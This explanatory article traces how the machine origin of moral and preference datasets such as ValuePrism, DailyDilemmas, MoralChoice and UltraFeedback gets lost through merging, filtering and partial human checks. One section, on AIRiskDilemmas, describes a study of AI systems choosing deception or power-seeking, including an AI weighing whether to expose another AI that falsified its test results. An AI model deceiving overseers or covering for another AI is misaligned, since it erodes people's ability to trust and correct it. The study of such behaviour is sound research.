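# How the machine origin of moral datasets is lost when they are merged, filtered and reused

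## Who writes the items and who gives the labels

A moral dataset is a collection of short texts about things that people do, or might do, together with judgments about them. One entry might pair "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" with the judgment that honesty counts against it. Researchers use these entries to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to test how they judge. People used to write the situations, or copy them from forums and advice columns, and other people judged them. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work. The attraction is the low cost, since a model can produce about 200,000 judgments for about $1,000.

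A dataset seldom has a single maker, because its items, labels, rationales and later checks can all come from different sources. The *item* is the text that researchers ask a model about, such as a moral scenario or a dilemma. The *label* is the judgment that goes with the item, such as "support", "oppose", "wrong", or the name of a value like honesty. If a benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare models) counts one label as the right answer, that label is the *reference label*. Many datasets add a written rationale of about a sentence that explains why the label fits, and sometimes people check the result afterwards.

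### Human, machine and human-checked labels

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) is an example of the older method. The dataset holds about 104,000 everyday situations and 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is expected that you report crimes." Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the rules and identified the action each rule is about. They also estimated how many people would agree with the judgment. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports that fifty annotators separately labeled each of 400 rules from the dataset.

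A *human label*, in the strict sense, is one that a person gives without first seeing a proposed answer. A *machine label* is one that a language model assigns. A *human-checked label* is a machine label that people saw and accepted, though they often check only a sample of the labels. A *machine-generated item* is an item whose text a language model wrote.

A machine-generated label that a person has checked differs from one that a person wrote. Someone who reads "honesty opposes this action" and marks it "correct" has confirmed only that the label is defensible. Asked to write a label themselves, the same person might have written "loyalty supports it". If people checked only one label in ten, no one has reviewed the rest, though the sample gives some grounds for trusting them.

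*Provenance* is the record of who or what produced each part of a dataset, from which sources and by which steps. This record can be incomplete even when people produced the whole dataset. The public release of Social Chemistry 101 has no information on the annotators' age, gender or income, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* includes those details only because its authors asked the dataset's creators for them.

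A *lineage graph* shows part of this record, with datasets as points and an arrow from each source to each dataset built from it. Social Chemistry 101 has four sources. Two are Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The others are ROCStories, a corpus of short everyday stories, and the advice column Dear Abby. These sources are *upstream* of Social Chemistry 101, and the datasets and papers that use it are *downstream*.

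### ValuePrism: situations from people, values from GPT-4

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built ValuePrism to study value pluralism, the view that several correct values can hold at once and conflict with each other. The dataset links 218,000 values, rights and duties to 31,000 situations.

People wrote the situations by typing them into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that passes moral judgment on short descriptions of actions. They had agreed that researchers could record and use their entries. Sorensen and colleagues cut the 1.3 million entries down to 31,000. Flan-T5, a smaller language model, filtered out entries that did not describe an action or had no bearing on morality. A keyword search removed questions, and a sampling step reduced the large share of toxic and sexual content. So a model helped select even the human-written part of the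 dataset.

The paper describes the situations as both human-written and real-life. They were written by humans, but the "real-life" description should be treated with caution because many visitors were clearly testing the machine. When the researchers grouped the situations by theme, by far the largest group was stealing bread to relieve hunger, with 732 entries. Killing a bear had 68, as did the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

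GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generated the rest of the data. The researchers prompted it with each situation, and it listed relevant values, rights and duties. It also explained each one and labelled its bearing on the action as "supports", "opposes", or "either" if that depended on context. Sorensen and colleagues thought that their own lists would be more accurate but that GPT-4's were often broader, and crowd workers would have cost too much at this scale. The whole GPT-4 run cost $1,043.80. Having crowd workers check a tenth of the data cost $4,680, which partly explains why a human check might stop at a sample.

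A script then split GPT-4's text into fields. GPT-4 had also marked each duty as "perfect" (owed to a particular person) or "imperfect" (owed to nobody in particular), but the researchers dropped this distinction from the final dataset.

One further label, whether a value is relevant to a situation, was assigned without a judge. The researchers needed examples of both answers to train models to predict relevance. They labelled a value "yes" if GPT-4 had listed it for the situation, and for "no" they drew values that GPT-4 had listed for other situations. Punctuality, for example, is labelled irrelevant to cooking a dinner that nobody else likes. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a value that fits the situation can be labelled "no" merely because GPT-4 didn't mention it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on these labels learns something closer to what GPT-4 would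 have listed than to what a person would find relevant.

One entry, from a visitor with an emergency, shows how the authorship divides.

| Field | Content | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital | A user of the Delphi demo |
| Value | Respect for the law | GPT-4 |
| Support/oppose label | Opposes | GPT-4 |
| Explanation | Obeying traffic laws is a part of living in a society governed by rules. | GPT-4 |
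| Relevance label | Yes | A rule: GPT-4 had listed this value for this situation |

GPT-4 listed seven more considerations for the same drive, including well-being and a duty to protect one's family, both of which support it. Crowd workers reviewed a tenth of the dataset, and all three annotators accepted 91% of the values, rights and duties in it, so those count as human-checked. The other nine tenths of the dataset has only machine labels.

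The paper ends with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire that dataset makers fill in about their own work. In it, Sorensen and colleagues say that Delphi's users wrote the situations and that GPT-4 generated the values, rights and duties, along with their support/oppose labels and explanations. They limit the dataset to research, rule out real-world decisions, advice and commercial applications, and release it only on individual request.

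They also give two reasons for making it. The first is to supply data for open models of value pluralism, starting with Kaleido, which they trained on it. The second is to find out which human values, rights and duties are already present in large language models. The second purpose requires machine-made labels, because the object of study is what GPT-4 has absorbed. Anyone who uses the same labels as a stand-in for what people think needs further evidence to justify that different use.

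The datasheet gives less detail about how the dataset should be used after release. It includes a request to cite the paper and an invitation for people who want to extend the dataset to get in touch, but no formal procedure for extending it.

### DailyDilemmas: GPT-4 writes the items as well

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the items as well. Its 1,360 everyday dilemmas each have two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. GPT-4 worked from seeds, which were short, human-written descriptions of actions from Social Chemistry 101. The researchers used human labels only to pick these seeds. To get dilemmas without an obvious answer, they chose actions on which crowd workers had expected people to split about evenly or 75% to 90% of people to agree.

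GPT-4 wrote a three-sentence dilemma from each seed: background, a point of conflict, and a question that leaves two ways to act. It then wrote a story of about 80 words for each action, describing how things might go wrong. Chiu and colleagues chose bad outcomes because they expected them to bring out more people and values, citing loss aversion, the finding that losses weigh on people more heavily than gains. GPT-4 then extracted the parties from each story, both those the outcome affects directly and those it affects less directly. Finally, it named the values at stake for each party and gave a reason for each value.

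The paper follows one seed all the way through.

| Field | Content, in brief | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed action | "When you don't like a certain food, eating it." | A crowd worker for Social Chemistry 101 |
| Dilemma | A friend has gone to great trouble over a dish that you dislike: eat it, or admit the truth? | GPT-4 |
| If you eat it | You get food poisoning and your friend feels guilty | GPT-4 |
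| If you refuse | Your friend is hurt and thinks you ungrateful | GPT-4 |
| Parties | You, your friend, other guests, a health care provider | GPT-4 |
| Values for eating | Respect for others' effort and self-sacrifice (you); care and effort (friend); professionalism and responsibility (health care provider) | GPT-4 |
| Values for refusing | Honesty and authenticity (you); effort and vulnerability (friend) | GPT-4 |
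| Reasons | A line for nearly every value, for example that you are expressing your true feelings | GPT-4 |

Nobody in the seed or the dilemma is ill. The health care provider appears because GPT-4 included food poisoning in its story about eating the dish, and the provider's responsibility was then added to the list of values for that action.

DailyDilemmas has no reference labels, because the researchers wanted dilemmas with no right answer, but the origin of its value lists still affects the scores. When a model picks an action, the scoring counts the values GPT-4 listed under that action as selected and those under the other as neglected. A model that chooses to eat the dinner politely is therefore counted as preferring responsibility, partly because of a medical emergency that another model made up. Such oddities may well average out over many dilemmas, but the scores would still depend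 on GPT-4's lists.

GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues had tried other models early on, including Meta's Llama-2-70B, but these could not follow the instructions. They ran GPT-4 at its least random setting. They then dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301 values, sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and took 80 from each. Because one model wrote all the dilemmas, the dataset does not average over many people's habits of mind as a crowdsourced one does.

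The researchers sorted the values under several well-known schemes and treated the distribution as evidence of GPT-4's own leanings. Truthfulness accounted for more than half of the values sorted under Aristotle's virtues. In a standard scheme of emotions, no values fell under surprise, aggressiveness or awe.

Chiu and colleagues checked DailyDilemmas only lightly. They used no outside annotators because some of the dilemmas might upset people. They compared 90 dilemmas with 30 Reddit posts themselves and judged about half of them similar. For five posts with close matches, they also found that about 60% of the values from the matching dilemmas appeared, in some form, in the top comments. Both tests measure whether the dataset resembles what people argue about online. Neither involved a person accepting or rejecting each value label, so the labels are machine labels that don't qualify as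 human-checked. The resemblance is also a little less impressive than it looks, because the posts came from an offshoot of the forum about behaving badly, and that forum had already supplied some of the situations in Social Chemistry 101.

A lineage graph shows that DailyDilemmas was derived from Social Chemistry 101, which was derived from Reddit, ROCStories and Dear Abby. These links are correct, but the graph is misleading because it shows only human sources. It leaves out GPT-4, which wrote DailyDilemmas, because GPT-4 is not a dataset. The graph needs a note on the link between Social Chemistry 101 and DailyDilemmas saying that a model wrote everything in DailyDilemmas.

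Even the human part of the record lost some detail in that step. Chiu and colleagues describe Social Chemistry 101 as a collection of "real user input from different subreddits", which leaves out the stories, the advice column, and the crowd workers who put the actions into words. The omission does no harm here, but it shows how quickly a description gets shorter, even with careful authors.

### AIRiskDilemmas: the same recipe with Claude

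In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to dilemmas that an AI system might face. In one, an AI system learns that another AI has been falsifying its test results, and that exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping dying patients.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, ten for each of 1,040 short two-choice questions about AI risk. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses the dataset, reports a full pool of 10,399 dilemmas. The original evaluation used a random 3,000 of them. Claude also named the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes. With a separate prompt, it tagged the actions that involve risky behavior, such as deception or power-seeking.

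The researchers paid people to rate how well the values Claude had named supported the action in 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas (5%). The average rating was 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the raters were judging labels Claude had already given, the value labels in this small part of the dataset are human-checked at best. The risk tags, on which the paper's findings about dangerous behavior depend, were not part of this check and are machine labels.

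It is hard to say how much of AIRiskDilemmas originated with people. Its 1,040 seed questions come from a dataset by Ethan Perez and colleagues, whose paper is about evaluations that models write, so even the seed questions may be machine-written.

### What the creators disclosed

All three papers name the model and print prompts it was given. At least one later paper, *Mind the Gap* (2026), takes its dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas and still names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that wrote them.

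The papers differ in how prominently they disclose the model's role. Sorensen and colleagues mention GPT-4's role in the abstract. The abstract of *DailyDilemmas* describes dilemmas "encountered in everyday life" and "relevant human values", and mentions a version of GPT-4 only as one of the models tested. *DailyDilemmas* discloses the machine origin in the caption of the first figure and in the introduction, and states explicitly in the appendix that GPT-4 generated the dataset. The abstract for AIRiskDilemmas says that the researchers "collect" the dilemmas. The paper identifies Claude as the writer in the methods section and again under limitations, where it warns that the dataset may share the model's cultural bias.

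Someone who had read only the abstracts for the last two datasets could easily take them for human work. The full papers do contain the information, so if a later user no longer has it, it was lost downstream. Merging can cause this when someone repackages several datasets as a *collection*, in one format and under one name, and the format has no column for who gave the label. Filtered data may be described with a word like "validated", which can mean that people read all of it, that they read a twentieth of it, or that another model read it. A translated scenario has a second author, often a machine, and a paper may mention only one of the two. Building a new test from old data probably loses the most information, because a label that GPT-4 suggested can become the right answer in the new test, with only a citation to show where it came from.

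## Merging datasets into collections and benchmark suites

To build a collection, someone chooses the source datasets, maps their fields to a shared set of columns, samples them so that the largest doesn't dominate, removes duplicates, and releases the result under one name. Information about who or what wrote each item can be lost at almost every step, usually without anyone deciding to remove it.

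Little information about machine origin is lost when the builder of a collection chooses its sources. The builder normally names and cites each dataset, so a patient reader can go back to the original papers.

Most of the loss occurs when a builder converts the datasets to shared columns. Suppose someone merges Social Chemistry 101, where crowd workers judged the actions, with ValuePrism, where GPT-4 did, and converts both sets of judgments to "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in a column called "label". Neither dataset needed a column naming the judge, because every row would have had the same entry and the paper already gave that information. In the merged table the judge varies from row to row, but no column records it, and the information is only in the two original papers.

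Sampling doesn't change who or what produced each label, but it changes the proportion that comes from each dataset. A dataset that made up half of the pool may supply a tenth of the sample, so its original size no longer shows how much it contributed.

Two datasets may contain the same scenario, particularly if both took it from the same forum. A simple deduplication script keeps the first copy it reads, so if a crowd worker labelled one copy and a model labelled the other, the order of the files determines which label is kept. If the two labels disagreed, discarding one also removes direct evidence of how well the model could stand in for people.

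Once the collection is released, researchers can cite it alone. Their readers then have to follow the collection's own citations to find the original papers' statements about GPT-4 or Claude.

A column naming the source dataset of every row would prevent most of this loss and take almost no effort to add. When a source itself mixes human and machine work, the table also needs columns for who or what wrote each item and who or what labeled it.

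### An invented merge of 10,000 rows

A hypothetical builder starts with three datasets of moral scenarios, called Crowd, Model and Mixed. People labelled all 6,000 rows of Crowd, and a language model labelled all 5,000 rows of Model. Mixed has 3,000 rows. According to its paper, a model labelled exactly half of them, but the file doesn't mark which half.

The builder deletes 2,000 duplicates, then draws 10,000 of the remaining 12,000 rows, with equal numbers labelled "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The released file has three columns: the row number, scenario and label. The accompanying paper gives the names and original sizes of the three sources.

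| Stage | Rows | Rows with a machine label |
|---|---|---|
| The three sources together | 14,000 | 6,500 (46%) |
| After removing duplicates | 12,000 | Between 4,500 and 6,500 |
| After sampling | 10,000 | Between 2,500 and 6,500 |

In total, 4,000 rows were removed. If people had labelled all of those rows, all 6,500 machine labels remain, and if the model had labelled them all, only 2,500 remain. The machine-labelled share is therefore between 25% and 65%, and nothing in the release narrows the range. A random draw would have kept the proportions roughly steady, but this one balanced the labels, and the model may have called things acceptable more often than people did, so the machine-labelled share may have changed.

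A source column would have helped a lot. Suppose it showed 4,300 rows from Crowd, 3,600 from Model and 2,100 from Mixed. Between 600 and 1,500 of the Mixed rows must then have machine labels, so the share across all rows is between 42% and 51%. Only a column recording whether a person or a machine wrote each label, filled in before the merge, would give the exact figure.

Someone who still had the three original files could match the scenarios by their text and rebuild the source column. Auditors such as the Data Provenance Initiative attempt this kind of tracing on a large scale. Even a perfect match would not show which labels in Mixed came from the model.

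### How often researchers reuse older data

Two reviews give some idea of how common reuse is. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) catalogued 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. They defined safety broadly enough to include 23 datasets about ethical, moral or social behavior, and Social Chemistry 101 is on the list. They started with 44 datasets they compiled themselves, added 51 that other researchers suggested after appeals on Twitter and Reddit, and found the last 49 by following references.

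Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 (58%) drew on older datasets, 10 entirely and 24 in part. In 2023, 10 of 43 (23%) did so. The review also found that models wrote all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023. The model used was most often a version of GPT-3.5.

Röttger and colleagues see the rise in reuse as a sign that the field is maturing. That seems fair, since reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare. It also means that more datasets have part of their history recorded in other researchers' papers.

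The review gives each dataset one code for its creator (human, machine or hybrid) and one for its source (original, sampled or mixed), with room for a free-text note, but no separate code for who or what labelled it. Its count of 21 fully synthetic datasets is therefore based on who or what wrote the items, and would exclude a dataset like ValuePrism, whose situations were written by humans. The review also acknowledges that it probably missed some datasets, because many relevant ones never use the word "safety".

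*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on subjects from medicine to computer code. A keyword search of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences found 2,189 candidates. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 from those. Of these benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included data generated by language models. Only about a third took their items from a single kind of source.

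These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their answers about the source of the items overlapped by only 54% on average. The article's recommendations also give somewhat different figures, 38.2% for reuse of earlier benchmarks or exams and 47.5% for synthetic examples. Bean and colleagues left out papers that merely repackaged earlier benchmarks, which excludes many of the suites most relevant here. As in the safety review, the coding covered the source of the items but not the source of the labels.

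Neither review measured lost provenance, which would require comparing what each dataset's creators disclosed with what later users wrote about it. Both reviews count a reused dataset the same way whether its history is complete or missing. Multiplying 42.6% by 31.2% would also not give a valid estimate of how many benchmarks inherit machine-written text, because Bean and colleagues did not record whether the reused benchmarks were machine-made.

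### UltraFeedback, from prompts to a second judge

UltraFeedback is a training dataset of scored chatbot answers. It isn't a moral dataset, although honesty is one of the four qualities the answers are scored on. It is useful here because researchers have described each stage of its history in print.

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) takes 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. It uses all the prompts in TruthfulQA and the FalseQA training set, 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, 20,000 from ShareGPT, and a sample from FLAN, itself a large collection of tasks. The paper's description of this step names all six datasets but not who wrote the prompts in each.

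Cui and colleagues then assembled 17 language models and had four of them, chosen at random, answer each prompt, which produced 255,864 answers. GPT-4 read the four answers to a prompt together and scored each one from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each score. In a separate pass it wrote a critique of every answer. Their table comparing UltraFeedback with other datasets has an "Annotator" column, which most merged tables lack, with the entries "Human" and "AI".

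Before training, researchers usually convert the scores into preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, point out that the ranking in a pair can come from people, a language model, or votes on a site like Reddit. The pair looks the same in every case. The paper compares 14 preference datasets, including a version of UltraFeedback with 60,908 pairs, and lists each as human, web or synthetic.

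Their results also show why people want machine judgments, and that a label isn't bad merely because a machine gave it. Training on UltraFeedback raised a model's average over 11 tests from 56.8 to 61.0, while the best human-annotated dataset raised it to 58.1.

In a further experiment, Ivison and colleagues merged six of the datasets to train a reward model, a model that predicts which answer a judge would prefer. Three of the datasets were annotated by humans, one was built from web votes, and two were synthetic. The paper names the datasets, so the origin is still on record at the dataset level. But the reward model learned a single notion of "chosen" from the combined judgments of crowd workers, forum users and GPT-4.

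GPT-4 scored the answers in the original UltraFeedback. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, kept the dataset's prompts and answers but used another model, PairRM, to decide which answer in each pair was better, because they were comparing sets of answers and wanted the same judge for all of them. They state the change openly and call PairRM the "ground-truth preference model", a substitute for expensive human preferences. Two papers can now both report training on UltraFeedback but have used different labels, and a reader who assumes that both sets came from GPT-4 will be wrong about one of them.

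Cui and colleagues tested how closely GPT-4 agrees with people on 400 pairs of answers. Three students independently marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss, so random guessing would agree about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 agrees with a student about as often as another student does, which is a decent argument for using it.

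The result has limits, though. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the other 300 came from three test sets. GPT-4 also disagreed with the majority on nearly a third of the pairs. The students judged the quality of chatbot answers, so the figures are not evidence that a model's moral labels agree with people's to the same degree.

### MoralChoice: machine-written scenarios that people checked

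Several suites include MoralChoice, which Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, a survey of the moral leanings of 28 language models. Each scenario gives a short context and two possible actions. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. In 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. The researchers based both sets on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill".

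GPT-4 wrote the low-ambiguity half. It produced 1,142 drafts, each with one favorable action and one that breaks a rule. The researchers removed duplicates and checked that the rest made sense. Three paid annotators then judged whether one action in each scenario was clearly preferable, and the researchers dropped every scenario that the majority found ambiguous, which left the 687 scenarios. People therefore at least checked the choice of the better action, and did so for every scenario rather than a sample.

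The high-ambiguity half began with 100 scenarios that the researchers wrote by hand, ten for each rule. They gave text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, five examples at a time and had it write more in the same style. They kept 680 of the 2,000 drafts after removing duplicates and incoherent ones by hand. Even if the 680 include all 100 handwritten scenarios, the model wrote the other 580. Across the whole dataset, models wrote at least 1,267 of the 1,367 scenarios, or 93%.

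Another set of labels records which rules each action breaks, as decided by a majority vote of three human annotators. A single dataset therefore contains machine-written text, a few handwritten scenarios, human-checked choices and human labels, and its high-ambiguity half has no reference labels.

Scherrer and colleagues explain all this in their section on generating the survey and name both models again in the caption of a results figure. In the abstract, they say only that they "design" the survey. One sentence would be enough to report that language models wrote at least nine tenths of the scenarios, people reviewed all of them, and people labelled the rule violations.

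### What suites tell readers about their moral tests

A benchmark suite loses less information about the origin of its data than a training collection does. It keeps its tests separate and usually reports a score for each, so the MoralChoice result is still labeled MoralChoice. But it shortens the description of the dataset, often to a single line.

*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets in six areas, including machine ethics. A table in the paper lists each dataset with a one-line description, the number of items used, and a mark that distinguishes older datasets from the suite's own. *TrustGPT* (2023), *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) and *XTRUST* (2024) also have sections on morality. The table below records whether each suite identifies who wrote the items and where the labels came from in the passage or table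 that introduces a dataset.

| Suite | Dataset | How the suite describes it | Writer of the items | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | ETHICS | Moral scenarios and their "moral correctness" | Not given | Not given |
| TrustLLM | Social Chemistry 101 | Social norms, each with an action and a label | Not given | Not given |
| TrustLLM | MoralChoice | Contexts with morally right and wrong actions | Not given | Not given |
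| TrustLLM | Its own test of emotion awareness | Short stories with four possible feelings | The researchers, then GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| TrustLLM | Its own test of perspective awareness | Social situations that turn on other people's beliefs | GPT-4, from 20 chosen examples | GPT-4 |
| *TrustGPT* | Social Chemistry 101 | Social norms with human judgments | Not given | Crowd workers |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* | MoralChoice | Gert's ten rules and the size of each half | Not given | Not given |
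| *XTRUST* | ETHICS and Jiminy Cricket | Tests of moral concepts and of moral recognition | Not given | Not given |

A one-line description can say where a dataset's contents came from. In the same TrustLLM table, the entry for HaluEval, a test of whether models make things up, describes its samples as "generated and human-annotated". *TrustGPT* describes Social Chemistry 101 with the words "crowd-sourced human evaluation labels", which give a reader nearly all they need to know what agreement with those labels means.

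TrustLLM clearly describes GPT-4's part in the tests made for the benchmark. For emotion awareness, Sun, Huang and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios by hand without answers, and GPT-4 expanded these into 200 with answers. For perspective awareness, GPT-4 supplied both the questions and the labels. GPT-4 then came first on both tests, and because TrustLLM discloses GPT-4's role, readers can ask whether writing the answers gave it an advantage. The table entry for MoralChoice gives them no reason to ask this, although GPT-4 wrote half of that dataset too.

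That entry also fits only the low-ambiguity scenarios, since the others have no morally correct action. The suite does score the two groups differently. On low-ambiguity scenarios it reports accuracy, so the reference label is the action that GPT-4 wrote as the better one and that annotators accepted. On high-ambiguity scenarios it gives credit for refusing to answer.

Other users' descriptions of the halves differ from the original. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics*, even a high-ambiguity scenario has one action that "aligns more closely with the commonsense". Scherrer and colleagues built those scenarios so that neither action would be clearly preferable. The later description therefore suggests that there is a right answer, though the creators did not provide one.

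*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) pools both halves as 1,367 moral scenarios and measures how often two models choose the same action. It treats no label as correct, so the origin of the labels hardly matters. The origin of the scenarios might matter a little, because the pool combines scenarios that two models wrote under different instructions.

Suites also add new material to the datasets they reuse. *DecodingTrust* (2023) evaluates the ethics of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with existing benchmarks and with adversarial prompts designed to mislead the models. According to Röttger and colleagues, it used language models to expand some of its data. An overall score for a suite like this can combine results on older items and on new ones that a model helped write, and readers can't tell the proportions from the score.

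When a suite doesn't say who wrote or labelled a dataset, readers can find out only by following the citation, which may be wrong. *XTRUST* credits ETHICS to Gui and colleagues and Jiminy Cricket, a set of text-based games with moral annotations, to Hariri. Röttger and colleagues list Hendrycks and colleagues as the creators of both. A reader who followed the citations in *XTRUST* would reach the wrong papers.

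## Filtering by models and checking by people

A reader who finds the right paper often learns that someone "validated", "curated" or "reviewed" the data after a model produced it. Any of these words can mean removing entries, checking their labels or relabelling them, and each of these steps affects provenance differently.

Suppose GPT-4 writes a scenario about a nurse who hides a mistake, and labels the nurse's action "wrong". A researcher or another model might then delete weak entries from the dataset. If this entry is kept, its text and label still come from GPT-4. If people instead see the scenario with GPT-4's label and accept the label, it becomes a human-checked machine label. If they label the scenario without seeing GPT-4's answer, the entry has a human label. The scenario is machine-generated in every case, because none of these steps changes its text.

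Filtering determines which entries remain in a dataset but doesn't change their content. For example, Flan-T5 was used to filter ValuePrism's human-written situations. Researchers can also combine filtering with human checking, as in the clear-cut half of MoralChoice, where they used annotators' judgments to decide which scenarios to drop.

### ValuePrism's human check

Sorensen and colleagues had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check GPT-4's output for 3,000 of the 31,000 situations. Three workers saw each situation with the values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had listed, its explanations, and its support/oppose labels. They judged, yes or no, whether each value, right or duty was "good (relevant, sensible, and reasonable)" and whether it bore on the action in the way GPT-4 had said. They could also tick a box and type in anything that was missing.

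All three workers called the value, right or duty good in 91% of cases, and all three accepted the support/oppose label in 87%. The figures for individual answers are 97% and 95%. Workers suggested something missing only 0.35% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues set a low bar for the workers' approval. They told workers to consider whether someone else could find an explanation reasonable, even if the workers themselves disagreed with it, and told them it was fine to find no bad examples. They say they did not ask for the workers' own judgments of the situation. The 91% therefore measures how often GPT-4's suggestions were defensible.

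The reported figure, that all three workers said yes to 91% of entries, also gives little information about which suggestions were bad. Three people who each said yes to 97% of entries at random would produce the same figure (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for the support/oppose labels, so when one worker rejected an entry, the others were hardly more likely than usual to reject it too. Sorensen and colleagues fairly point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer is the same.

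Another of the team's studies suggests that the workers were not just clicking "yes". Crowd workers in that study judged support/oppose labels from several models, and accepted 93.1% of GPT-4's but only 72.3% of those from the smallest version of Kaleido. People doing this kind of task evidently reject bad labels when there are enough of them.

Sorensen and colleagues also surveyed 613 people in the United States about 683 of the values, rights and duties, spread over 100 situations. They asked, "Do you personally agree with this value claim, as related to the action?" People agreed 81% of the time. The comparable figure from the first check is the 97% of individual answers, because the 91% required three people to be unanimous.

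Some claims got much less agreement than average. Only 8% of respondents agreed that a duty of gratitude might be a reason to tip one's landlord, though a worker might approve that claim as something a person could reasonably think.

The share of people who reported a missing perspective rose from 0.35% in the first check to 30% in the later survey. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because the survey asked about missing perspectives directly, whereas the earlier form had an optional box. Many respondents also wrote only "Yes" or something hard to express as a value, right or duty. Even so, the first check's low figure is weak evidence that GPT-4's lists were complete.

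### Accepting an answer and giving one

Neither study shows what people would have written without seeing GPT-4's list. Psychologists call the pull of a first suggestion on later judgments *anchoring*. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it in a preregistered experiment, one whose hypotheses were recorded in advance.

In one study, 410 people tagged quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston, and five people tagged each quotation. The New York conversations were about health and vaccines, and annotators could choose from 20 tags, such as vaccine hesitancy. A control group saw only the quotation. Other groups also saw tags suggested by a model, either as text under the quotation or already highlighted on the form. A tag counted as correct if at least three of the five people chose it.

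People accepted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of tags significantly. When the researchers then scored language models against these tags, the models' measured performance rose significantly because the tags had become closer to the models' answers, even though the models themselves hadn't improved.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because the groups with suggestions did about as well as the control group on questions testing whether they understood the task. They also reported more confidence in their answers. They weren't faster, although they had one extra question to answer for each quotation.

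Tagging remarks about vaccines differs from judging moral dilemmas, so the size of the effect may not be the same. But in both tasks several answers are plausible, which is the most important similarity. The annotators in this experiment could also pick any other tag, whereas ValuePrism's workers could only say yes or no to the label they were shown.

People don't accept every label they are shown, though. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many wrong suggestions. Annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) complained that a model's labels were too broad and too sensitive to particular words. A human check will probably catch a plainly wrong label, but it is much less likely to reveal that most people would have chosen a different, equally sensible one.

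### What a checked sample says about the rest

ValuePrism has about 218,000 values, rights and duties, so checking a tenth of the situations covers roughly 22,000 of these entries. If the sample is typical, about 9% of the other 196,000, or nearly 18,000 entries, would also get at least one "no" from three workers. Nobody knows which entries these are, so each unchecked label is still only a machine label.

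The estimate also stops applying once someone selects from the dataset. Suppose a later researcher wants a hard test and keeps only the situations in which the values GPT-4 generated conflict. The acceptance rate for those might be well below 91%, and the original paper gives no way to calculate it. The researcher could look up which entries the workers saw, if the release marks them, or pay for a new check. Quoting the 91% for the new test would be a mistake, even though every label in it comes from ValuePrism.

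### One set of labels, four measures of agreement

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise which value a short Russian text expresses. The possible answers are the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, among them security, tradition and benevolence. Models chose the labels first, and then people labelled the same texts from scratch.

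The researchers started with 70,649 texts from existing collections. ValueLlama, a model specialised in measuring values, labelled them, and GPT-4.1-mini independently labelled 43,165 of them. The two models agreed on 14,516. The researchers then took the 100 highest-scoring of these texts for each value, 1,000 in all, and limited how many could come from one source.

Twelve annotators then labelled the set, two to each text. They saw the text and the ten values on screen and had to choose one value. According to the study's description, the interface did not show the models' choice, so these are strictly human labels. Comparing them with the models' labels gives several quite different percentages.

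| What the researchers counted | Result | What an author can say |
|---|---|---|
| Texts where at least one of the two people chose the models' label | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%) | The label is nearly always a reading that some person shares |
| Texts where both people chose it | 611 of 1,000 (61.1%) | Two people independently arrived at the label for about three texts in five |
| Single human judgments that matched it | 78.1% of 2,000 | A person labelling one of these texts picks the models' label nearly four times in five |
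| Texts where the two people chose the same value as each other | 624 of 1,000 (62.4%) | People themselves often disagree about the main value in these texts |

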